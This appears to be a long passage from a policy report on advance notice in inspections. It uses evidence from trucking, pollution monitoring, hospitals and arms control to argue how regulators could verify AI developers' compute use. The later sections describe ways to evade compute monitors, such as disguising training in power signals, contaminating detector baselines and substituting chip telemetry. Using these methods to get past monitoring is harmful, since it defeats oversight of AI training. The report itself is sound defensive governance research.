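Many small operators avoided the inspectors. Balthrop told FreightWaves, in *The ‘ingenious strategy’ behind most truckers’ least favorite week of the year*, that about 5% fewer one-truck firms were on the road during the main annual blitz. Gordon, writing for Balthrop's university, puts the share staying home at 14% to 16%. The missing trucks tended to be older and harder to maintain. Their absence makes the inspected trucks look better, but it can't explain the whole improvement, which began about a month before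 the blitz, when those trucks were still working.

Balthrop's study measured both what inspectors found and how firms behaved around the campaign. A company can't prepare for a surprise blitz, and one that lasts a day or so gives it little reason to expect more inspections later. So the result doesn't show how companies would respond if a regulator replaced all its announced campaigns with frequent surprise ones and publicized that policy.

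Raw failure rates don't show the effect of notice either. At the announced blitz in 2021, inspectors removed 16.5% of the vehicles they checked from the road. On an unannounced day in April 2026, they removed 14.3% of 4,021 (Transport Topics, 2026). But the second campaign counted only brake problems, and it took place five years later.

Liang (2023), in *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, matched inspection and crash records for more than 23 million trucks from 1996 to 2018. Immediately after an inspection, a truck's accident rate rose by 44.6%, and the increase lasted for at least two weeks. Accidents involving reckless driving and poor maintenance both increased. Liang estimates that this effect causes about 1,800 extra accidents a year. Inspectors pay less attention to trucks that have recently passed, so drivers can expect less scrutiny for a while after an inspection.

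The rise was smaller, or even reversed, in states with less predictable inspection schedules. States that chose trucks more by chance and less by the time since their last inspection also did better. Liang didn't compare announced with unannounced blitzes, so these results don't contradict Balthrop's. They show that a truck can become more dangerous after passing inspection, which roadside violation counts wouldn't capture.

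### Pollution and patient deaths

Some of the most convincing evidence of temporary compliance comes from satellite data. Many American air monitors measure particle pollution only one day in six, to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to measure pollution around those monitors every day. Nothing else in local life follows a six-day cycle, so any regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days is probably a reaction to the schedule.

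The satellite data showed 1.6% less pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared after a period of good air. Zou found no such gap at sites with daily monitoring, or after a monitor had shut down.

These are measurements of the pollution itself, so the air was actually cleaner on monitored days. Zou also found that polluters cut their emissions on those days and did not just shift them to the next. But the official readings still made the other five days look cleaner than they were. Local governments may have contributed to the cleaner air on monitored days, since they were 10% more likely to ask residents to cut pollution then.

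Some local governments may have gone further and switched monitors off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitor shutdowns coincided with days when the authorities expected bad air. They studied more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of monitors with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. The missing readings look like concealment, because a shutdown keeps high pollution readings off the record but doesn't reduce pollution.

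People in hospitals change their behavior even when an inspection is a surprise. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, arrives unannounced and puts them under considerable pressure during its visits. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied patients at 1,984 hospitals who were covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people and some others. Of those admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for differences among the patients, the gap was roughly one fewer death for every 830 admissions.

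The drop in mortality was larger in major teaching hospitals and went away when the surveyors left. Patients admitted that week did benefit, but Barnett and colleagues couldn't tell what the staff had done differently, since infections and other safety indicators did not change significantly. Because every survey in the data was unannounced, the study doesn't measure the effect of notice. It does show that inspectors who come unannounced still don't see a normal week, because behavior changes once they arrive.

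### Foreign drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally told foreign drug factories about inspections well in advance, while inspecting most American factories without notice. There is little good evidence on how the results compare. Pink Sheet's *HHS OIG* reports on an audit by the health department's inspector general, who found that the FDA had dropped a poor inspection history from its criteria for unannounced inspections. The auditors warned that this could reduce the number of unannounced inspections abroad.

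If the FDA surprised mainly factories with bad records, its inspectors would find more violations on surprise visits even if surprise made no difference, so a simple comparison with announced visits would mislead. Foreign and American factories differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show whether surprise matters. A fair test would randomly assign similar factories to visits with or without notice, but no such study seems to be available. For now, the case for surprise inspections of foreign drug factories is mostly inferred from studies of other industries.

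### Why the results differ

Firms seem to use a warning mainly when a bad result would harm them. Notice appears to have had a large effect in Arizona, where a kitchen could lose its operating permit or get a poor public grade, and almost none in Denmark, where hospitals in the trial risked neither their accreditation nor their reputation. In Zou's data, which come from a single program, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days also almost disappeared when a county was safely below the limit.

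The Danish trial was also too small to detect many of the effects that researchers found elsewhere. If surprise had raised the number of faults found by 31%, as it did for critical violations in Las Vegas, the difference in Denmark would have been about one percentage point. A difference that small is well inside the trial's margin of error, so the two studies' results may be consistent.

The difference between trucks and kitchens probably has more to do with how often each was inspected before. Maricopa County was already inspecting kitchens without warning two to four times a year, so the scheduled visits removed an effective threat. Truckers can go years without an inspection, so an announced blitz gave them a new reason to worry. Lazear's theory favors announcing enforcement in that situation.

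Some programs combined notice with other help. The lasting part of the improvement in Minneapolis may have come from the interview, which an inspector could also hold at the end of a surprise visit. With notice, the right manager will be there and have time to talk, which is a good reason to make an appointment for teaching, but not necessarily for the inspection itself.

What counts as success also depends on the purpose of the inspection. A health department that wants clean kitchens may be pleased if restaurants scrub them before each visit, especially if it visits often. For a researcher who wants to know how clean the kitchens usually are, the same scrubbing is a source of error. An inspector of training compute is closer to the researcher, because the inspector wants to find out what a developer did before the visit.

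### What carries over to AI developers

A kitchen that cleans its counters before an inspection serves safer food that day. But once an AI developer has finished a forbidden training run, a warning can't produce even temporary compliance, because changing the logs doesn't change the run. The warning can only help the developer put its records in order or falsify them. Tidier records would spare the inspector some false alarms, but without an outside copy of the logs, tidying and tampering are hard to tell apart afterwards.

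Developers could alter logs quickly, just as Las Vegas restaurants fixed faults while the inspector was next door. The 48 hours' notice that an Australian hospital might get would give developers far too much time to change their logs, though it would matter less for a count of chips.

For a rough sense of scale, the restaurant results can go into the simple inspection game from the theory of inspections, where a surprise visit detects a violation with probability 0.6 and cheating is worth 100. If notice cut detection by 53%, as in Arizona, the probability would fall to about 0.28. The expected cost of cheating would then be:

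0.2 × (10 + 0.28 × 1,000) = 58

The developer would cheat. With the Las Vegas figure for critical violations, the detection probability would be about 0.46 and the expected cost 94, so the developer would still gain slightly by cheating. AI developers have more technical skill than restaurants and more at stake, so a warning could reduce detection further where logs are the main evidence.

Trucks are a better comparison for chips. A large developer, like a large trucking fleet, can't shut down for three days to avoid an inspection, but it may be able to keep some of its equipment away from inspectors. Roadside inspectors see only the trucks on the road, and inspectors who visit declared data centers see only the chips in them. Only an outside record, such as chip sales records, would show that chips were missing.

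The results for restaurants in shared buildings suggest that inspecting one data center will warn the others, probably within minutes. Makofske recommends sending teams to large buildings so that several inspections can start at once. An AI regulator could do the same with a developer's sites, or at least secure the logs for all of them before questioning anyone. It might also have to consider other developers, since news of a surprise inspection would spread quickly in such a small industry.

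The EU could repeat Maricopa County's mistake if remote inspections under Article 75a of its AI Act required officials to book each session with the company. A standing connection that officials could open at any time would at least remove the need for an appointment.

Daily monitoring removed the gap that Zou found in air pollution. According to figures from 1993, it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. Continuous measurement of a data center's power use might likewise cost less per day of data than occasional measurement, because most of the cost is for installing and maintaining the meter. The monitor shutdowns that Mu and colleagues studied suggest that the developer should not be able to switch the meter off.

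Inspectors also need to stay unpredictable over time. Truckers grew careless after an inspection because they expected a lull before the next one, and a developer could likewise treat the weeks after a visit as the safest time to start a forbidden run. An occasional second visit soon after the first would make that riskier. Chilean vendors, however, got better at cheating when officials came very often. A developer audited every month with the same checks might learn how to pass them, so regulators should vary the checks as well as the dates.

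A conventional trial of notice in AI inspections would be hard to run, because even 23 hospitals were too few to detect a moderate effect and there are fewer frontier developers than hospitals in that sample. Researchers could get more direct evidence from exercises on a test cluster. One team would carry out a hidden training run and receive either no notice, two days' notice or two weeks' notice of an inspection. A second team would then inspect the logs and machines without knowing whether there was anything to find. Enough repetitions would give a detection probability for each length of notice.

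## The record of arms control inspections

Arms control treaties set how much warning a host gets before an inspection, and the hosts are governments, which can hide things far better than a restaurant or a trucking firm. Treaty inspections are therefore a closer guide to inspecting AI developers than most of the field studies, although the record contains only a few well-documented disputes and no controlled comparisons. In Iraq and Iran, officials used warning or delay to move equipment and refit rooms. Inspectors still found evidence, mostly because the equipment was bulky or had left uranium dust behind, but a training run has no obvious equivalent of the dust.

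### Notice periods in the treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary gives the notice periods for routine inspections and for "complementary access", an extra right to visit other places in countries that have accepted an additional protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, allowed short-notice visits and resident inspectors.

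| Inspection | Minimum notice | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, a week elsewhere, none for a portion of visits | Access to agreed points and records |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already working at the site (less in exceptional cases) | Access to any place on the site |
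| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Access within 108 hours of arrival |
| INF short-notice inspection | 16 hours before the team reaches the country | Team names the site 4 to 24 hours after landing and gets there within 9 more |
| INF resident inspection | None | Inspectors live beside the factory |

The notice period alone can understate how long a host can delay access. Under the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the minimum notice is 12 hours, but the host and inspectors may spend days negotiating the site's perimeter. With the minimum notice, a host can keep inspectors out for up to five days after learning which site they want to see, or about 39 hours if the site is a plant it has already declared.

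The host has up to 12 hours after the team arrives in the country to start recording departing vehicles, so trucks can leave unrecorded for up to a day after the warning. Inspectors are never allowed to search departing staff or their private cars. That rule hardly matters when the item to be hidden is a chemical reactor, but an engineer could carry a developer's training logs out in a pocket.

The INF Treaty handled the same problem better. Under its inspection protocol, archived by the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, the host had at least 20 hours' notice that a team was coming but did not know at first which site it would inspect. Within an hour of the time set for naming the site, the host had to stop missiles and launchers from leaving it. The host therefore had about an hour to act on the site's name. But a government with violations at only one site could have started hiding them as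 soon as it learned that a team was coming. Withholding the site's name would create little uncertainty in a country with three large data centers and rather more in one with 40.

Hosts can also anticipate visits. A 2014 IAEA guide for governments says that requests for access at two hours' notice are unpredictable, but that an operator might expect one after declaring important changes at its site or receiving questions from the agency.

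Inspectors sometimes give notice for practical reasons unrelated to secrecy. One country's uranium mine is so remote that inspectors need a chartered flight, so they give more than 24 hours' warning. At a shut-down power plant, a notice arrived after everyone had gone home, and the IAEA agreed to send notices early in the day from then on. Several countries changed their laws to make unannounced visits workable, since a rule that a government official must be present can force inspectors to arrange a visit in advance.

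### Random visits backed by daily declarations

The IAEA's most useful precedent for AI may be the short-notice random inspection, which it developed for plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator normally sends a daily declaration to a secure electronic mailbox, listing what has arrived, what is in process and what is about to leave. Time stamps and digital signatures show when it made each entry. The operator must keep the listed items on site for an agreed period, usually one to three working days. Inspectors arrive on randomly chosen dates, typically with less than 24 or 48 hours' notice, and compare the items with the declarations.

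The operator can't tailor its records to the visit because it filed them before it knew inspectors were coming. It also can't ship the items away in time. Suppose inspectors come on 10 of 250 working days and the plant holds each item for two days. A false entry then has about an 8% chance of being subject to an inspection. If the operator makes 20 such entries at separate times, there is about an 81% chance that at least one will be.

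A developer could likewise file a daily record of its training jobs and keep the underlying logs and checkpoints for a fixed period. A day's notice would then weaken an inspection much less, provided the daily record was detailed enough for inspectors to detect a forged log. These measures wouldn't expose a developer that had filed false records from the beginning and kept matching files.

Random visits can also be cheaper than constant supervision. IAEA inspectors used to stay on site throughout transfers of spent fuel to dry storage, sometimes waiting for weeks when the plant's machinery broke down. The IAEA replaced this constant presence with cameras, mailbox declarations and unannounced visits, and says the change saved both the agency and the operator considerable money.

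Plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges keep the machines secret. In the early 1980s, the countries and operators involved agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. The limit works because two hours is enough time to cover a sensitive component but presumably not to rearrange the pipework of a hall that has been making weapons-grade material. The same limit would not work for training logs, because a developer could alter one in far less than two hours.

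The IAEA also inspects several plants at once, or within a short time, to stop them from lending each other material that inspectors would then count twice. An inspector who visits one data center in March and another in April could just as easily count the same AI chips twice.

### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty avoided the problem of prior notice at missile factories by keeping inspectors on site. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Ural region, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. Both posts closed on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, the American defense agency that now runs such inspections.

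The Votkinsk plant had made the banned SS-20 and continued to make a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar-looking stage. American inspectors watched the exits from outside the fence. Under the protocol, also reproduced by FAS, they could weigh and measure every vehicle that came out and image the contents of any missile canister. They could also look inside a canister eight times a year. If they chose the eight themselves, a cheater couldn't rely on any particular canister staying shut.

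Stationing inspectors at the Votkinsk plant didn't prevent every dispute. In March 1990, during an argument about the Americans' new X-ray scanner, a railcar carrying an intercontinental missile left the plant. Lifflander (2015) calls this "Votkinsk missile crisis" a rare low point for the treaty. The inspectors couldn't stop the railcar, but Washington knew about the problem immediately, whereas a visiting team might have arrived weeks later and found nothing wrong.

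Watching a factory gate works for missiles because they are huge and have to leave the factory to be useful. It would work fairly well for AI chips, since they arrive and leave on trucks. But it wouldn't reveal a training run, which can begin on chips that are already inside and whose results can leave over a cable. To detect one, a resident inspector would need access to the computers' job records, which is much more intrusive than watching the gate.

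### Managed access

Hosts accept intrusive visits partly because of *managed access*, which lets them shield secrets as long as they still answer the inspector's question. Under the IAEA's additional protocol, a country can request managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, but the restrictions must not prevent inspectors from credibly assuring that there is no undeclared activity. The version published by the UK government (2024) also restates the agency's duty to take every precaution to protect industrial secrets.

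The chemical weapons treaty is more specific about what a host may hide. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to listed chemicals and their breakdown products. It may also ask inspectors to choose only a set number of buildings to enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not violate the treaty, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

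Some of this would transfer easily to a data center, where an inspector could pick racks at random and count their chips without learning anything about the developer's methods. Logging off the computers would not transfer, because the computers hold the evidence. The host would need another way to answer the inspector's question, such as showing job times and chip counts while masking the code and experiment names. If it masked too much, the inspector couldn't tell a forbidden run from a permitted one.

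Security staff check each photograph the IAEA takes, and the agency can leave the original at the site under its own seal. This keeps secret information in the building and prevents the host from altering the picture without breaking the seal. The same practice would fill a gap in Illinois's audit law, which lets a developer forbid its auditor from taking any copies away. The auditor could leave a sealed copy of the training log at the developer's site and compare it with the developer's version a year later.

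### Iraq in 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq did secret work in other buildings on the same site. The usual estimate was that Iraq needed at least four or five more years to make enough material for a bomb. David Kay, who led some of the inspections after the war, told the US Senate that Iraq had been 12 to 18 months away.

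The UN Security Council made full inspections a condition of the ceasefire with Iraq. In late June 1991 an IAEA team, guided by American satellite images, asked to enter a barracks at Abu Ghraib. Iraqi officials kept the team out for three days, and by the time they opened the gates, the equipment in the images was gone.

On 28 June the team arrived without warning at a military site near Fallujah. Guards again refused entry, but the inspectors spotted a line of trucks leaving by another gate and photographed the loads while Iraqi personnel fired into the air. The trucks carried parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in early July, and inspectors later examined equipment it had buried in the desert.

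A three-day delay gave Iraq enough time to empty one site, but the equipment was too heavy to move discreetly, and someone outside the country already had pictures of it. An AI developer would have similar problems if it tried to move 1,250 servers, but it could delete their logs without those problems.

Surprise also helped inspectors find records. In September 1991 a team entered a building in Baghdad early in the morning and found documents on the design of a nuclear weapon, which Iraq could have burned within hours of a warning. When the inspectors refused to give the documents back, Iraqi guards held the team in the parking lot for four days.

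### Kalaye Electric and Turquzabad

Kalaye Electric was a workshop in Tehran where Iranian engineers tested single centrifuges until 2003, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. When the IAEA took an interest early that year, Iran said the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never tested them with nuclear material. Iran let inspectors see part of the premises in March and the rest in May, but refused to let them wipe surfaces for samples until August. By then it had refitted much of the interior, and the inspectors warned that the changes might affect their results.

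The wipes still picked up particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002.

Such particles are far too small to see and settle on walls, ducts and tools. An inspector needs only a few, so a cleaner has to remove practically all of them. A laboratory can measure the mix of uranium isotopes in a single particle, which shows whether someone has enriched it and how far. But the result can mislead. Iran said that the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad, and the IAEA's later analysis largely supported this. The particles exposed a false statement about testing, but Iran probably had not made weapons-grade uranium at Kalaye.

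Iran had warning before inspectors went to Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, because Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced at the UN in September 2018 that Iran was keeping nuclear material in a warehouse there. Satellite images from that year show containers leaving the site and workers scraping the ground. IAEA inspectors took samples in February 2019, about five months after the speech, and found particles of processed uranium. Iran never gave an explanation that the agency considered technically credible. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment from an undeclared program at Turquzabad until 2018, but it didn't know where the containers had gone.

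In both cases, inspectors could still tell that uranium had been there despite the delay. But at Turquzabad the delay allowed Iran to remove the containers, which mattered more. Similarly, an AI inspector trying to stop the use of a forbidden model would only partly succeed by learning that a cluster had trained it if the developer had already moved the weights elsewhere.

Long gaps in access also make the accounts for other sites less reliable. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA received no accounting reports from Iran through early September and inspected only the Bushehr power plant, in late August (IAEA, 2025). The agency warned that the longer it couldn't verify Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could no longer vouch for that material.

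### Whether a training run leaves particles

A training run leaves no known physical residue as persistent as uranium dust, and properly overwriting a disk destroys the log that was on it. How hard digital evidence is to erase depends on how many copies exist and who holds them. A backup on an engineer's laptop may survive a clean-up because nobody remembered it, just as a uranium particle can survive in an overlooked duct.

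More durable traces lie outside the developer's control. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list satellite and heat images, electricity use, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. As an example of effective whistleblowing, they cite three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. The case led to a $415 million settlement, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

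None of these traces identifies the activity as precisely as a uranium particle does. Wasil and colleagues think electricity figures can give a rough estimate of a site's total computation, though perhaps one accurate enough only to catch large violations. A whistleblower can say what the run was for, but may be mistaken or have a grudge. An AI inspector would therefore have to combine several weaker traces.

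### The Uppsala analysis

The broadest recent attempt to draw lessons for AI from arms control treaties came from a two-day workshop that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University organized in April 2026. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In treaties between two countries, the parties' own inspectors did the work 95% of the time, and an international institution supplied the inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied them 47.4% of the time. If these percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, institutions supplied inspectors for 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in larger ones. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send data continuously, at eight to nine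 times the rate of the parties' own inspectors. All ten clauses that forbid interference with another country's satellites and similar surveillance were in two-party treaties.

These figures record what governments agreed to and don't measure how well it worked. Institutions may use more cameras because cameras catch more cheating, or because a small staff has to cover many countries. The IAEA, for example, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The analysis also doesn't compare detection rates with and without prior notice.

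No country appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, despite public accusations of cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that countries don't request one when a great power backs the suspect. They give no figures to support this, and there are other plausible reasons. The accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and the accused may retaliate with its own request.

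Their proposed AI inspectorate would remove the need for an accuser. It would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any data companies volunteered. Inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites and respond to requests from governments. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

An automatic trigger would probably lead to more visits than there have been under the chemical weapons treaty, but it would also produce false alarms. If the system checked 500 data centers every month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would trigger 60 needless inspections a year. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but miss more violations. A host that knew the threshold could stay just below it, or could treat crossing it as notice that inspectors were coming. Adding some random visits would make both tactics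 riskier. A country with a powerful patron could still refuse entry, because an automatic trigger can't force it to admit inspectors.

### How far the analogy holds

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three weaknesses in the comparison with AI. The first is that AI is dual-use. They point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same computing cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not only whether a substance is present.

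But sarin is an unusually easy case. Enrichment plants can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, so IAEA inspectors have long had to check how far an operator has enriched its uranium, not just whether it has any. A limit on training compute would give AI inspectors a comparable quantity to measure. Compute is a less reliable measure, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation, while the physics of a bomb doesn't change. The analogy therefore holds better for a treaty that limits compute than for one that bans dangerous abilities.

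Pay is another weakness of international inspectorates. Their inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention also limits its staff to seven years of service, so it loses experienced people.

This looks more like a budget problem than a flaw in the analogy. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than a third of the yearly rent for a cluster of 10,000 chips at $2 an hour per chip. Many of them would not need to be top researchers, because counting chips and comparing records require other skills. A few would still have to understand training code well enough to recognize a false explanation, and some of those would presumably expect to work later for the companies they inspect.

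The third weakness is speed. Chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. The IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve its model additional protocol. At that rate, AI capabilities would change substantially 3 to 12 times in the same period.

Wasil and colleagues are more willing to borrow from other fields. They offer a precedent for most of their methods and argue that several imperfect checks can cover one another's gaps, though they concede that some of the hardware they want still needs development. The treaties also contain a partial remedy for slowness. The IAEA and a government can revise the detailed arrangements for a plant without amending the safeguards agreement, and the INF parties could likewise agree on improvements to their inspection protocol without amending the treaty. An AI treaty could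 fix the right of entry and the notice period, and leave chip types, compute thresholds and log formats to a technical annex that inspectors and governments revise every few months.

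## Checking computing hardware at a data center

A right of entry is useful only if inspectors can work out what a data center contains and what its machines are computing. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building with existing technology, but they learn almost nothing from the count about what the chips did last month. Researchers are developing instruments that could record the chips' activity between visits, but have mostly tested them on single chips or in simulations. Advance notice can make a one-off count unreliable, but it matters much less when instruments run all year.

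### Counting the chips

No public account describes a full inspection of an AI data center, so the sequence here combines published proposals with ordinary auditing practice. The example is again the cluster of 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers.

Inspectors begin with purchase records, ideally before they contact the developer. Chip makers, server builders and customs offices can supply the serial numbers of shipped hardware. If sellers shipped 10,400 chips and the developer declares 10,000, it has to account for the other 400, which may be spares, returns or chips at another site. This check finds chips that the developer bought openly but did not declare, but misses those it got through a shell company or a smuggler. Asking the developer for its inventory would warn it of the inspection, so a standing register is better. Scher and Thiergart propose one in which chip owners and data center operators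 report where the chips are to a central regulator, and they estimate it would take less than a year to set up.

On arrival, the inspectors should randomly choose which servers to open, sampling from every position on the floor plan, including racks that the developer describes as empty. If 2% of the servers are fake, a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one fake. No machine should move between halls until the inspectors finish, or one server could stand in for another. The sample can reveal missing and substituted machines, but it can't cover a room that isn't on the plan.

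At each sampled server, the inspectors read the serial number on the chip's label and the one stored electronically, and compare both with the seller's list. A mismatch can expose an older chip with a new label, but a careful cheater could print false labels and alter the software that reports the stored number. Some chips, including the H100, also hold a private cryptographic key that they can use to sign a random message from the inspector. A counterfeit would need a copy of that key to pass this check, and Scher and Thiergart think it is unclear how well current chips protect the key.

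Then the inspectors give the sampled machines a calculation of known size. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. With n = 32,768:

2 × 32,768³ ≈ 7 × 10^13 operations

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second needs at least 0.07 seconds for this multiplication, and a chip with half that speed needs twice as long. To check an answer C for A × B, the inspector picks a random column of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, allowing for rounding. This takes about 6.4 billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes similar tests that work without trusted software on the chip, including one that uses response times to check whether data is in the chip's own memory.

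The calculation exposes dead, slow and counterfeit chips. It could miss a server that secretly forwards the question to a faster machine, so the inspectors should unplug the network cables first. They should test all the sampled servers at once, because in ordinary training every chip waits for the slowest one, and stopping a single server stops the whole run. At $2 per chip-hour, a ten-minute halt costs about $3,300. Testing 150 servers one after another would cost about $500,000.

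Finally, the inspectors look for rooms, power cables and network lines that don't match the plan. They can measure the building inside and out and follow each cable from the transformer. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the declared machines and their cooling would need about 16 megawatts. If the utility's records showed 24 megawatts, the difference could supply another 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA, whose inspectors check a plant's design during construction, when hidden rooms and pipes are easier to find. The search would miss a cluster in another building, and the power estimate could be too imprecise to reveal a small hidden one.

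Advance notice has little effect on an inspection of walls and cables, but it can badly distort a chip count. With two days' notice, a developer with 400 undeclared chips could truck away the 50 servers that hold them, and the count would match its declaration. Replacing missing machines would take longer. A one-off count should therefore be unannounced. If that is impossible, inspectors could at least have cameras on the exits before they give notice.

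### Watching for movement

Cameras and seals keep a hardware count current by showing when equipment is moved. Data centers already have security cameras, and the IAEA uses cameras that show signs of tampering if opened. Cameras cannot show what a server computed, however, and Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement to other methods.

Seals are harder to use in an AI data center than in a store of nuclear fuel because staff often open the racks. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues report, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day. Not every failure requires a new part, but if every rack had a seal, staff would regularly break seals for innocent reasons. It probably makes more sense to seal the instruments and little-used doors, and to film the racks and loading bays.

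### Recognizing training from its power use

During training, chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for it in simulated readings from a power meter on a whole data center. The cycle's frequency drifts when chips overheat or network links become congested, so a search for one fixed frequency fails. Their program instead tracks the most plausible path of the changing frequency, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

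When the operator made no effort to hide, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Two meter readings a second were enough. Checking every five minutes would still produce about three false alarms a day, so an inspector would want to combine readings over a longer period.

Of eight ways to disguise training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the program over five-minute windows. The strongest version hid up to 73% of these windows, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93% to 267%. If that held at full scale, the example run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP would need between 6 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

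The simulation gave one large job 90% of the computing power and treated a few small training jobs as normal background. A secret run that used 5% of a site's power might therefore pass as background. The main tests also assume that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths out the rhythm. Batteries that a company installs to protect the grid might smooth it out. These are reasons to try the method at a real data center before a regulator relies on it.

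An instrument closer to the chip gives a much more detailed signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to pick up the magnetic field of the changing current. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power dips briefly when the software updates the weights, as the chip then spends more time moving data than calculating.

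The researchers also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. A classifier trained on three of the disguises detected the fourth at least 99% of the time in three of the four cases. The exception was a method that updates only a small part of the model and mixes the updates with a lot of inference. It was detected 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time when the researchers added a rule that checks for the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, but a developer with spare chips could tolerate that.

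### Comparing the chip with its declared work

Because inspectors can't anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work, they could record what permitted work looks like and investigate anything different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. Although the detector learned only from inference and idle time, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

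At that rate, a large cluster would produce many false alarms. If each of 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 1,100 an hour. They could respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, which a large training run would cause, but a small run might escape detection.

Kimpson also found that an operator can weaken the detector by secretly training a model while the inspector records permitted work to set the alarm threshold. The hidden training raises the threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work reduced detection of one disguised run to zero. The detector raised no alarms that would reveal the fault, and it still recognized undisguised training, so a test with undisguised training would not expose the problem.

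Advance warning therefore matters even for continuous monitoring, when inspectors set it up. An operator that knows when they will record the reference can prepare a contaminated one. The inspectors could control the software during the recording, or record the reference on their own chips, as Baker and colleagues propose. The second option adds a difficulty, because a reference recorded on one set of chips then has to be valid for another.

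### Telemetry that the chip reports itself

Nvidia's data center chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and other readings, so a regulator could use these without installing probes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises that it had not seen.

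These results are most useful for cloud companies. A customer who rents chips can disguise a job but can't normally change the readings that the cloud company collects. A developer that owns its chips controls the software that takes the readings, and could substitute old readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method depends on hardware that prevents tampering when the developer owns the chips.

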